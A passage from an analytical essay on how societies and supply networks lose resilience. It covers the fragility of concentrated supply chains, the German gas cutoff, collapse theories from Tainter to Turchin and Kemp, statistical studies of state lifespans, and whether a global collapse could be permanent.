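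Elliott and colleagues also prove that, across a range of profitability levels, firms' own choices leave their links almost exactly at the edge. When suppliers are very reliable, a firm can neglect its links and still expect to get what it needs. When suppliers become somewhat less reliable, the firm has more reason to maintain those links. These two responses balance close to the edge because a tiny change in everyone's links there makes a large difference to how reliable suppliers are. More profitable networks settle safely above the edge, and the least profitable ones never start operating.

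The proof covers goods that need three or more inputs, though calculations suggest the result also holds for two. The result still holds if firms know that a shock may come, as long as the shock is not too likely. Firms and products can also differ, but then when one product becomes fragile, so does every product that depends on it.

This is a more precise version of Manheim's argument that firms underinvest in resilience. But it differs from erosion, because a network could be close to collapse from the day it forms, even if its reserves have never fallen.

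#### What the model leaves out

Unlike buyers in the model, real buyers hold stocks, accept poorer substitutes and pay extra for scarce parts. They can also find new suppliers, although evidence that Elliott and colleagues cite suggests this takes several quarters. The collapse in the model is therefore short-run, and Elliott and colleagues expect production to resume once firms have rebuilt their links, unless firms lose confidence in one another and stop investing.

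On the other hand, the model assumes that a firm's possible suppliers do not share sources, which leaves out the problem of the pigment factory, so real networks could be more fragile than the equation suggests. The model shows that a precipice is possible, but not whether any real network is near one, because nobody has measured *x* for a whole economy.

### How concentrated supply is

Critical minerals provide the clearest support for premise 1. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*, the top three refining countries' average share of the market for key energy minerals rose from about 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024. China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the agency examined. It mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined about 91% of them. China's share alone puts the Herfindahl index by country at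 no less than 0.36 for mining and 0.83 for refining. A new mine in Australia therefore adds little independence if its ore must be refined in China.

Advanced chip production has also become more concentrated. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips, but by 2025 only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue that year. It had begun making advanced chips in Arizona but still made most of them in Taiwan. All three companies depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns, and a fourth chipmaker would depend on it too. When an earthquake struck Taiwan in 1999, the price of computer memory rose fivefold worldwide, according to Sheffi and Lynn.

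Chipmaking is concentrated partly because modern factories are so expensive. Twenty small chipmakers might provide more independent sources of supply, but their chips would be much worse. Firms and governments are trying to reverse this concentration. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that companies increasingly see dependence on rival countries for rare earths or semiconductors as a vulnerability, and are diversifying even where it costs more.

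National food supplies have become more diverse, but also more alike. In *Increasing homogeneity in global food supplies and the implications for food security*, Khoury and colleagues (2014) studied the food available in 152 countries between 1961 and 2009. The typical country added crops to its food supply and relied less on its main one. But countries increasingly relied on the same crops, such as wheat, soybean and palm oil, and their food supplies became about 36% more similar to one another. This made a typical country less vulnerable to the failure of its traditional staple, but the world more vulnerable to the failure of a major crop. In 2023, sugar cane, maize, wheat and rice still made up about half of the world's crop production by weight, according to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization.

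Crops can be less independent than their number suggests, because different varieties may share a gene. By 1970 most American maize, sold by many seed companies under many names, carried the same trait, which made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, and the disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop that year. Seed companies switched back to older lines without the trait within about two years, but only because someone had kept those lines when they had little commercial use.

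The evidence for premise 1 is strong for mineral refining and advanced chips, at least up to 2025, and mixed for crops. These measures don't show how much harm a disruption would do, because that depends on what buyers can use instead.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas is the most thoroughly studied recent test of substitution. Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia in 2021. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of economists forecast that a complete cutoff would cost Germany 1% to 3% of its output in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. Many opponents of an embargo feared that chemical and glass factories would close and that the industries that depended on them would then fail.

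Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that German output grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the final quarter and then stagnated. Germany replaced much of the missing gas with imports from other countries, including liquefied gas shipped through Dutch terminals. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it also used about 20% less gas than in previous years, as industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by up to 20%, but overall industrial production declined only slightly, and Moll and colleagues found no substantial cascade.

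The economists had a stake in this conclusion, because Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast. They also acknowledge that actual growth doesn't show what would have happened if Russian gas had kept flowing. But the most pessimistic forecasts are hard to defend, because if the cutoff had reduced output by 12%, an economy that barely grew would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

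#### Why a little substitution helps so much

Moll and colleagues explain the outcome with a standard formula for production. An elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily firms can replace one input with others. If σ is zero, gas and the other inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and losing 20% of the gas means losing 20% of output. Let *g* be the fraction of the usual gas supply that remains. If gas accounts for 1% of costs and σ is only 0.05, then

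output = (0.01 × g⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19)

where normal output is 1 and the exponent 19 comes from (1 − σ) ÷ σ. With g = 0.8, output falls by just 2.7%, the figure that Moll and colleagues report. Because gas is a small part of the economy's costs, even clumsy replacements stop it from becoming a complete bottleneck.

The same formula shows the limits of substitution. Output falls by 11% if 30% of the gas disappears, and by 36% if half of it does. Germany had to cope with a reduction of only 20% because other countries sold it gas to replace much of what it had lost. It relied both on using less gas and on having independent suppliers, and either alone might not have been enough.

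The economist Tarek Hassan, in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), agrees that the forecast was right but stresses that it assumed firms and households would still have price incentives to save gas. A government that had held prices down completely might have removed those incentives.

The German case does support premise 2 in one respect. In 2021 the Russian company Gazprom kept the German gas stores it controlled almost empty and cut its usual pipeline deliveries by nearly a fifth. The public hardly noticed, probably in part because data on gas flows were hard to get. Although this was a deliberate reduction over months rather than erosion over decades, it shows that even a country's winter fuel reserve can fall without much alarm.

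### When substitutes are missing

Some inputs are harder to replace than gas was. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. These magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, but carmakers had few alternatives they could use within weeks.

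Exports recovered by August, mainly because China granted more licences, not because buyers had found other sources. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. The disruption was brief, but buyers had little control over when it ended.

Japan's experience suggests that alternative supplies can take years to build. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, the Japanese government financed an Australian producer, and companies learned to use less of the materials. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. During that time, a new restriction could still have stopped many Japanese factories.

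Cuba's fuel crisis of 2026 shows what can happen when a country cannot turn to other suppliers. Germany lost its main source of gas but had money, ports and willing sellers. Cuba had little foreign currency to buy replacements for the fuel the US blockade kept out. The comparison is imperfect because Cuba also had neglected power stations, and it lost a larger share of a fuel supply that mattered more to its economy. But it suggests that the number of producers in the world matters less to a country than the number that can and will sell to it.

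Accounts of industrial accidents can also disagree about how well substitution worked. In 2012, a fire in Germany stopped a plant that made a chemical used in cars' fuel and brake lines. Sheffi and Lynn say that the plant supplied almost half of the world's needs and that engineers found alternatives in time to prevent shutdowns. Elliott and Golub put its share at about a quarter and say that several carmakers' production lines stopped. Since these accounts disagree about whether production stopped after a well-known fire, estimates of how an economy would cope with a much larger shortage deserve caution.

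### Trade as insurance

The strongest objection to treating global supply links as a danger is that isolation has often been far deadlier. In nineteenth-century India, a district whose rains failed could starve while others nearby had grain. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (2010) that poor rainfall caused far fewer deaths once railways reached a district. A railway made each district more dependent on the outside world but let it buy food when its own harvest failed.

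The benefit extends beyond food. *Diversification through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2020) estimated that trade had on balance made national economies less volatile in recent decades, because a country that buys from and sells to many others depends less on conditions at home. The effect varied between countries, and trade can increase volatility if it leads a country to specialise in a few risky industries.

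Producing everything at home would not necessarily make supply safer. A country that replaced five equal-sized foreign suppliers with one domestic factory would gain political control but raise its Herfindahl index from 0.2 to 1. A domestic earthquake, strike or policy mistake could then interrupt its entire supply. Adding a sixth supplier elsewhere might offer more protection, as long as it did not rely on the same pigment factory, refinery or strait as the other five.

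But trade protects a country from shortages only if others have goods to spare and are willing to sell them. Importers can find plenty of sellers after a poor harvest in one region, but would find few after a volcanic winter that ruined harvests on every continent. Governments can also restrict exports when buyers most need them. In 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice sales to protect their own consumers, and importers rushed to buy what was left. The world price roughly tripled within months, although that year's rice harvests were good.

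## What the decline of past societies shows

To find out whether whole societies run down their reserves in the same way as water pipes and supply chains, researchers have to study the hundreds of past states that came to an end. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) gives one of the most influential explanations of why societies collapse. He argues that solving problems makes a society need steadily more resources to run.

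### The rising cost of solving problems

A society that faces famine, invasion or feuds between towns usually responds by adding something, such as granaries, a larger army or a new layer of courts. Tainter calls the accumulated specialists, rules and administration "complexity". People tend to start with solutions that take few resources and work well, so later additions take more resources and achieve less. Economists call this diminishing marginal returns.

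Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* units of complexity cost *C* units of output and bring a benefit of 10C − C².

| Complexity, *C* | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

At 7 units the society gets the same benefit as at 3, but uses more than twice the resources. It can draw on the surplus in an emergency. If a failed harvest destroys 10 units, the society can absorb the loss at 7 but not at 8.

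Tainter argues that rulers go beyond 5, where each addition lowers the benefit, because new problems keep arriving. A bigger army may save the state this year, while the damage from overtaxing farmers to pay for it appears later. A new source of wealth or energy, such as conquest or coal, can raise returns for a time. Without one, the state spends its reserves on ordinary running costs until it meets a shock too large for its remaining reserves, or until its taxpayers stop supporting it.

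#### Roman coinage

Tainter's main example is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid well at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized Macedonia's treasury and could stop taxing themselves, and in 130 BC they annexed Pergamon, which doubled the state's budget. But Rome could plunder a province only once, and then had to govern and defend it for centuries. After Augustus largely ended the expansion, the empire had to live off its yearly harvests.

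The Roman government rarely borrowed or changed its tax rates, so emperors had few ways to pay for an emergency. In AD 64 Nero began adding more cheap metal to the denarius, the silver coin used to pay soldiers, and later emperors did the same.

| Emperor | Reign (AD) | Average silver content of the denarius |
|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% |
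| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% |

Over the same period a legionary's yearly pay rose 78%, from 225 to 400 denarii. If the coins had all weighed the same, the silver in that pay would have risen by only 13%. Debasement let emperors promise much more money with little extra silver.

The Roman emperor Antoninus Pius left 675 million denarii in the treasury when he died in 161. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced long wars on the northern frontier and a plague that killed up to a third of the people in some areas, and he spent the savings and auctioned imperial valuables. Between 235 and 284 the empire had at least 27 recognised emperors and nearly broke up. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it with a larger army, a larger bureaucracy and heavier taxes. By the 370s farmers in some provinces had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land, which Tainter blames mainly on taxation.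 The last western emperor lost his throne in 476.

The coins are good evidence for premise 1, since they record the decline of one reserve over more than a century. They fit the other premises less well. The decline was not hidden, because people could tell good coins from bad, and money changers in the east eventually refused to give small change for imperial money. The plague and the wars were not modest triggers either. The silver content also shows how short of money the emperors were, but not how close the empire was to collapse. By the 260s the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver, yet the western empire survived for another two centuries, and Constantine introduced a gold coin that held its value for seven centuries.

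#### Objections to Tainter

Tainter concedes that nobody can test his theory quantitatively on ancient societies, because none kept the necessary records. This leaves it open to the same charge of circularity as Homer-Dixon and colleagues' account of overload. He also argues that the theory can incorporate most rival explanations, including drought, invasion and class conflict, which makes it hard to imagine a collapse that would count against it.

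Some evidence conflicts with this account of Rome's decline. The historian Peter Heather argued in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that archaeological surveys show a prosperous countryside across much of the fourth-century empire, when, on this account, heavy taxes should have been ruining it. Heather puts more weight on the growing strength of Rome's neighbours and on the arrival of the Huns, whose advance pushed other peoples across the frontier.

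The eastern half of the Roman Empire is also difficult for Tainter's theory to explain, since it had much the same institutions as the western half and outlasted it by almost a thousand years. Tainter replies that the east was richer and less exposed. By one estimate, the western government had a third of the eastern budget and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that an empire's fate depends on the hazards it faces as well as on the returns to complexity.

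### Rival elites and inequality

In Tainter's account, a state declines because it costs too much. Structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed and Peter Turchin extended, puts more emphasis on conflict within the ruling class. It identifies three pressures that build up over generations:

- Ordinary people become poorer, often because a growing population pushes wages down and rents up.
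- The families who profit from cheap labour grow in number and wealth, until there are far more candidates for powerful posts than posts. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction". Some of the losers then organise popular anger against the government.
- The state spends more than it collects and can no longer pay its army or buy off its opponents.

Turchin combines the three in an index:

political stress = popular hardship × elite competition × weakness of state finances

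The index is the product of three factors, so it more than triples if each rises by half. It stays low if one factor is close to zero, so a solvent state may survive a good deal of public anger. Much of what the index measures is growing stress rather than erosion, but weakening state finances are a loss of reserves. In *Growth and Decline*, Roman and Palmer (2019) use a mathematical model of Rome's army and coinage to connect the theory with Tainter's evidence. They conclude that preventing decline would have required strong central control.

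In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) simulated the theory for Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Each simulated state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors. While the state expands, new land and deaths in battle leave room for more warriors. Once rivals or distance stop the expansion, the warriors keep multiplying. When their number in any region reaches 85% of what the land can support, the state splits and its factions fight a civil war.

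The simulation's growth rate suggests how long this takes. Population grows at 1.35% a year when land is plentiful and more slowly as the land fills up. If a region starts with a third of the warriors it can support, and we ignore war and migration, it reaches 85% after

ln[(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.333 ÷ 0.667)] ÷ 0.0135 ≈ 180 years

A state could decline within about two centuries without a foolish ruler or a drought. Bennett's model roughly reproduces the number, size and duration of large states over three thousand years. But Bennett chose the place and date of several technological advances to match the historical record, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

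Turchin predicted in 2010 that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Protests and riots did become more common in the United States, but a forecast that broad had a fair chance of coming true even if his theory were wrong. The theory also explains unrest and civil war better than collapse.

#### Goliath's curse

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) treats inequality as central to why states collapse. Kemp argues that people lived in fluid, egalitarian groups until about 12,000 years ago, when they began to depend on "lootable resources" such as grain, which a few could seize and control. Kemp calls the states that grew out of this "Goliaths". They tend to fall when elites compete and the gap between rich and poor widens, and then new ones rise. According to a review in The Tyee (2025), this analysis owes much to Turchin. Kirkus Reviews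 quotes Kemp's figures that states last 326 years on average, but the largest last only 155. If a state's risk of ending were the same every year, these averages would imply a yearly risk of about 0.31% for states overall and 0.65% for the largest.

According to Publishers Weekly, the book's thesis is that out-of-control oligarchy has caused societies to break down throughout history. A claim this general is hard to establish. Nearly all large farming states were very unequal, including the ones that lasted, so inequality can explain their fall only if the more unequal states fell sooner. The difference in lifespan between large and average states doesn't show this, because large states also had longer borders and more distant provinces to control.

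Kemp also argues that collapse often benefited ordinary people. The Tyee reports that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. Skeletons can show that survivors were well fed, but any fall in population leaves more land for each survivor, whatever caused the deaths. Wages in England rose after the Black Death for a similar reason. Better conditions for survivors therefore don't show that a collapse benefited the population as a whole, which includes the people who died.

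### Do states weaken with age?

If reserves tend to shrink over time, older states should be more likely to fall than younger ones. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The study covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas.

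Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible causes. They can't distinguish among these, because their method uses only the dates when states began and ended. The risk of a state ending eventually levels off. If reserves shrank indefinitely, that risk should keep rising, as it does for people, whose chance of dying doubles every six or seven years.

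#### The missing young states

A simpler explanation may be that short-lived states are missing from the data, which would make young states look safer than they were. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) points out that a state that fell after twenty years may have left few traces, or historians may have classed it as a rebellion. Seshat, one of the two databases in the study, mostly samples at intervals of 100 years, so it could easily miss a state that rose and fell within a century.

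Wand's model assumes that every state faces the same constant risk, λ_s, and that its chance of entering the database grows with its lifespan *t* at a rate λ_p. The number of recorded states that ended at age *t* is then proportional to

e^(−λ_s t) × (1 − e^(−λ_p t))

The first factor represents survival and the second the chance of being recorded. If both rates are 0.5% a year, figures chosen only for illustration, the records would give this misleading picture:

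| Age of state | True yearly risk of ending | Chance of being recorded if it ends at this age | Yearly risk calculated from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 86% | 0.46% |

The calculated risk rises steeply for about two centuries and then flattens, although no state in the example weakens with age. At these rates, half of all states would be missing from the records.

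Wand compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which gives lower scores to models that fit well with few parameters. On the study's other database, MOROS, the ageing model scored better by about 1.1, which favours it by odds of only about 1.7 to 1. Its advantage was somewhat larger on Seshat. Wand presents this as a warning about historical data, not a refutation. The evidence for ageing is still weak, because it is hard to tell from lifespans alone whether states weaken with age or historians overlook the short-lived ones.

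#### What counts as the end of a state

Kemp's MOROS database covers more than 440 states, but many of the endings it records were not collapses. Its dates follow expert opinion, and experts do not share one definition of when a state ends. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an end may be a full collapse, a change of dynasty in China, or a change of political form such as Rome's shift from republic to empire. Rome was growing more powerful at the time. The database also leaves out some of the most famous collapses, including those of the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, because it was unclear whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended.

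Other studies have found different patterns. Kemp cites an analysis of 42 ancient empires in which the risk of ending was constant, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African states, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then fell, and later rose again. New governments often have untested armies and disputed borders, so it would be surprising if they were always safest when young.

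### Tree rings and the Pueblo societies

Researchers need a continuous record, not just a list of dates, to learn what happened inside a state before it ended. One of the best comes from the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States. Archaeologists have recovered timber from Pueblo buildings, and its rings show the exact year people cut down many of the trees.

Scheffer and colleagues used these records to look for critical slowing down between about AD 500 and 1300. During that time construction repeatedly grew and then dropped sharply, as people left settlements and adopted new styles of building and pottery. The researchers checked whether the autocorrelation of the yearly number of felled trees, usually measured over 60 years at a time, rose in the years before five of these transformations.

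It rose before four of the five. In a test against 1,000 randomised versions of each series, the combined probability of such a result arising by chance was 0.0038, or about one in 260. The fluctuations also grew larger, as the theory predicts.

Drought alone does not explain the pattern. The team reconstructed how much of the region was suitable for maize each year and found severe dips in every period, but the societies survived most of these dips. Around 1150, construction began to decline before the drought arrived. Other archaeologists have found that violence increased towards the end of several periods, and in southwestern Colorado it followed peaks in inequality. These findings suggest that internal tension left communities less able to survive bad harvests than they had once been, which supports premises 1 and 3.

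The last of the five transformations differed from the others. In the late 1200s, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The warning signals were erratic beforehand, and construction ended during a severe climatic downturn. Scheffer and colleagues therefore attribute the departure partly to climate and outside pressure, though an earlier drought may already have weakened the communities. They also caution that the data for this period are noisy because it was short. If their main interpretation is right, the most dramatic of the five transformations fits the erosion argument least.

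The study has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the start of each decline by eye, and they looked only at periods that ended in a transformation, which exposes the result to the prosecutor's fallacy. They also measured people's willingness to keep living in the old way only indirectly, through tree felling.

### Do frequent setbacks make societies stronger?

Manheim worries that when failures are rare, people let hidden weaknesses build up. If so, populations that suffered more setbacks should have coped better with later ones. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for this pattern in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population, since more people usually leave more remains. They found 154 downturns, periods when the index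 fell well below the expected trend.

For each downturn, they measured how far the index fell and how much of the loss it had regained by the end. On their recovery scale, an index that fell from 100 to 60 and climbed back to 90 would score 0.6. The median score was 0.64. Populations that had more frequent downturns lost less and recovered more, and frequency was the strongest predictor of both. Farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than most other groups, which may be how they became more resilient.

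This is weaker support for Manheim than it first appears. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and even in the region with the most frequent downturns they came only about once every 400 years. No one could have applied the lessons of one downturn to the next, so any learning must have passed through customs, crops or institutions, and the study does not identify which. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, because a region can fit many downturns into a millennium only if most of them are short. The study excluded regions with no recorded downturns, which would have made a useful comparison. It also could not measure learning in populations that died out completely.

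The results do not conflict with the claim that states weaken with age, because a population can become better at surviving bad centuries while its governments rise and fall. But the results give a modern government little reason to tolerate small failures. A power cut that reveals a faulty transformer is useful if engineers then fix it, but a society that learns a similar lesson through a century of depopulation suffers far greater harm.

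### Collapse or transformation

Some archaeologists object to the word "collapse". *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee largely as a reply to Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse*, argues that societies have rarely vanished. More often, people moved, changed their government or abandoned a burdensome way of life while keeping much of their culture. The Maya left most of their great southern cities in the ninth and tenth centuries, but cities further north continued to flourish, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. The claim that the Maya disappeared is false, and it leaves living Maya people out of their own history.

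Tainter defines collapse as a substantial loss of social and political complexity, within a few decades, in a society that had been complex for more than a generation or two. A society can collapse in this sense without anyone becoming worse off, and Tainter describes collapse as an economising process that may benefit much of the population. Some overtaxed Romans welcomed the invaders, and North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then declined again after the eastern empire reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

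In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins used the remains of everyday goods to challenge the view that Rome's end was fairly gentle. In Roman Britain, even modest households had well-made pottery from specialised workshops. In the fifth century those workshops closed and people in Britain stopped using the potter's wheel for generations, so ordinary families lost out as well as the imperial government.

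These accounts differ partly in the places they describe and partly in the questions they address. Language and religion can survive even when a large share of the population dies. If collapse means a lasting loss of order and subsistence, Roman Britain may qualify, but Italy in the first decades after 476 does not, because its new kings kept the Senate and much of the old administration. The southern Maya cities are an uncertain case because archaeologists disagree about how many inhabitants died and how many moved away. Most of the Pueblo transformations probably don't qualify. The standard list of collapses therefore exaggerates how often societies have met disaster, as critics of the word "collapse" argue, although a few entries belong on it.

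### How far the lessons apply today

The end of a state is a poor measure of the danger its people face. Of the quantitative studies here, only Riris and colleagues tried to track population, and nobody has a comparable series for food supply or public order across hundreds of states. We therefore can't use the average lifespan of ancient states to estimate how likely a modern society is to collapse.

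Modern economies also have resources that ancient ones lacked. By one estimate, farming provided about 90% of the later Roman government's revenue, so a run of bad harvests weakened the army as well as the food supply. Moving a wagonload of wheat 480 kilometres by road doubled its price, so inland towns could starve while others had grain to spare. Engines, fossil fuels and world trade have largely removed this limit on moving food, at least for countries that can pay. Modern governments can also borrow in an emergency instead of debasing their coinage.

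Science might allow societies to escape diminishing returns by finding new sources of energy and better ways to use them. Tainter doubts this, because research has diminishing returns too. He cites a calculation suggesting that research spending had to grow by 4% or 5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, which could not continue forever. But he says his modern examples are illustrations, not a full examination of any economy. Average income worldwide has risen by more than half since the book appeared in 1988, so diminishing returns in particular fields have not so far prevented overall wealth from growing.

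Tainter also believes that a state can collapse only in a power vacuum, because a strong neighbour would otherwise take it over first. On this view, in a world full of competing states, one could collapse only if the others did too. Somalia is a counterexample. After its central government fell in 1991, the country went years without an effective national government, yet no neighbour annexed it. States today are less likely to be conquered than ancient ones were, so a weak state can stay independent and still fail to provide order.

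Modern societies are more vulnerable than ancient ones in one respect. Most people in the Roman Empire lived on the land, and many could feed themselves when the government disappeared. In rich countries today, fewer than one in twenty workers is a farmer, and those farmers depend on fuel, machinery and fertiliser from elsewhere. Tainter expected the collapse of an industrial society to cause an enormous loss of life, even though many earlier collapses had made ordinary people's lives easier.

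## Whether erosion could become global and permanent

Most past collapses were regional, and people elsewhere kept the goods and knowledge that the ruined region had lost. While the pottery workshops of Roman Britain were closing in the fifth century, Constantinople was growing and building new city walls. Erosion would endanger civilisation as a whole only if failure reached nearly every society (premise 4) and recovery was very slow or never came (premise 5).

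### Many societies

The world has about 200 countries, and they have rarely declined together. Premodern states lasted a few centuries on average, but others usually replaced them. Tasmanians lost some of their tools over thousands of years, and the people of nearby Flinders Island died out, while technology advanced in most of the world. The economist Michael Kremer judged such losses to be "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole", as Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?*

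Suppose the world consisted of ten regions, each with a 30% chance of deep decline in a given century. If the declines were independent, the chance of all ten regions declining in the same century would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

Competition between states should make global, permanent erosion even less likely. A state with deep reserves can survive a war or famine that ruins its rival, which gives other states a reason to copy it. Prussia, for example, rebuilt its army and administration after Napoleon defeated it in 1806.

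But competition favours reserves only if states need them often enough. Suppose a country that pays for reserves grows by 2% a year, while an equally rich rival without reserves grows by 3%. A crisis leaves the prepared country unharmed but destroys 30% of the rival's output. If crises come more often than about every 37 years, the prepared country pulls ahead. If they come once a century, the rival is still almost twice as rich after its first crisis. Countries that prepare for rare disasters can therefore fall behind those that don't. Manheim similarly argues that markets may not evolve towards resilience as ecosystems do, partly because large firms are displacing diverse ones.

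### Why declines might coincide

The ten regions may also share a cause of decline. Suppose this cause raises each region's chance of decline to 90% in one century out of ten, and the chance in other centuries is 23%. Each region's average risk is still 30%, but the chance that all ten decline together is 3.5%, almost 6,000 times as high as before.

Shared suppliers are one such cause, since every maker of the most advanced chips depends on the same Dutch company. Shared technology is another. Manheim points out that most servers run Linux and most desktop computers run Windows, so one flaw can affect organisations worldwide. In 2019 an outage at Salesforce, which many companies use to track customers, briefly halted sales work across several industries.

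Governments also copy one another's policies. International banking rules agreed in 1988 did not require banks to hold capital against loans to the governments of rich countries, and more than a hundred countries adopted a version of them. European regulators kept this treatment for their own governments' debt, so banks could buy Greek bonds without raising more capital. When Greece cut its repayments in 2012, the losses helped to ruin the largest banks in Cyprus.

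Falling birth rates are the most widespread of the trends that countries share. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026), two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population constant without immigration. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), estimate that global fertility had probably fallen below this replacement level by 2026. They split fertility into a worldwide component, which peaked in 1978, and a separate trend for each of 236 countries. The country trends now drive the decline, with 219 negative and none levelling off.

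If each trend were equally likely to rise or fall, we would expect about 118 to fall. So many falling at once suggests a common cause, even though the statistical model treats the trends as separate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that the cause is modernity itself, which makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. A low birth rate isn't itself a loss of reserves, but it leaves fewer workers to support each pensioner, and countries can't all make up the shortage through immigration.

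These links make it more likely that many societies will decline at the same time, but not that every one of them will fail. Countries start with different reserves, and a shock that ruins nine regions may leave the tenth with working factories, universities and seed banks. That region could help the others rebuild, as Japan's undamaged cities helped Hiroshima. Premise 4 can hold for a global catastrophe even if some regions escape, but the loss is permanent only if no surviving region can restart progress.

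### Stagnation rather than extinction

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The classes are defined in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible.

| Class | What happens | Could erosion cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | Unlikely by itself, because many farmers, herders and fishers could survive without power grids or governments |
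| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | The closest fit |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in an irreparably bad form | Possible, if survivors rebuild with worse values |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them | Only in a distant future |

Bostrom describes three kinds of permanent stagnation, and erosion could lead to any of them. In unrecovered collapse, people lose their advanced technology and never regain it. In recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps recovering and collapsing again. In plateauing, progress stops without a collapse.

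Permanence is a demanding condition. Suppose a ruined civilisation has a 1% chance of reindustrialising in each century and a 0.01% chance of dying out from a natural disaster. The second figure is roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of natural risk in *The Precipice* (2020). The civilisation would then have a 99% chance of reindustrialising before it died out. The odds would be even only if its chance of reindustrialising were also 0.01% per century.

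Ord's estimate is based on how long humanity has survived. The risk researcher Seth Baum objected in 2023 that the survival of hunter-gatherers is weak evidence about the dangers to a connected industrial civilisation. This objection is weaker for scattered farming communities after a collapse, which would resemble those earlier societies more than ours does.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

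Most research on recovery starts from sudden mass death. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed between half and 99.99% of humanity. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 people. Rodriguez thought the survivors were unlikely to die out within decades, because scattered groups could live on stored food while they learned to farm or fish. This is an argument against extinction, but it doesn't establish whether the survivors' descendants would ever build factories again.

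The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that humanity would probably reindustrialise even if 99% of people died. The remaining 80 million would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, buildings, libraries and some trained specialists. MacAskill also points to Hiroshima, where some trains and water pumps were running within days of the atomic bomb and the population recovered within about a decade. But the rest of Japan could send help to Hiroshima, so its recovery is a poor model for recovery from a worldwide collapse.

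Survivors who lost agriculture could probably invent it again, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world. There is less evidence that they could repeat the Industrial Revolution, which began only once, in Britain. That may be because it spread before another could begin elsewhere, but one case is too few to estimate how likely a second would be.

#### Lost techniques and burnt coal

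Manheim doubts that people could simply return to older methods once the equipment and skills are gone. Old software may not run on new computers, and people may no longer be able to make the old ones. Even a rich government can struggle to repeat its own work, as happened with Fogbank, a warhead material whose makers lost the method for producing it.

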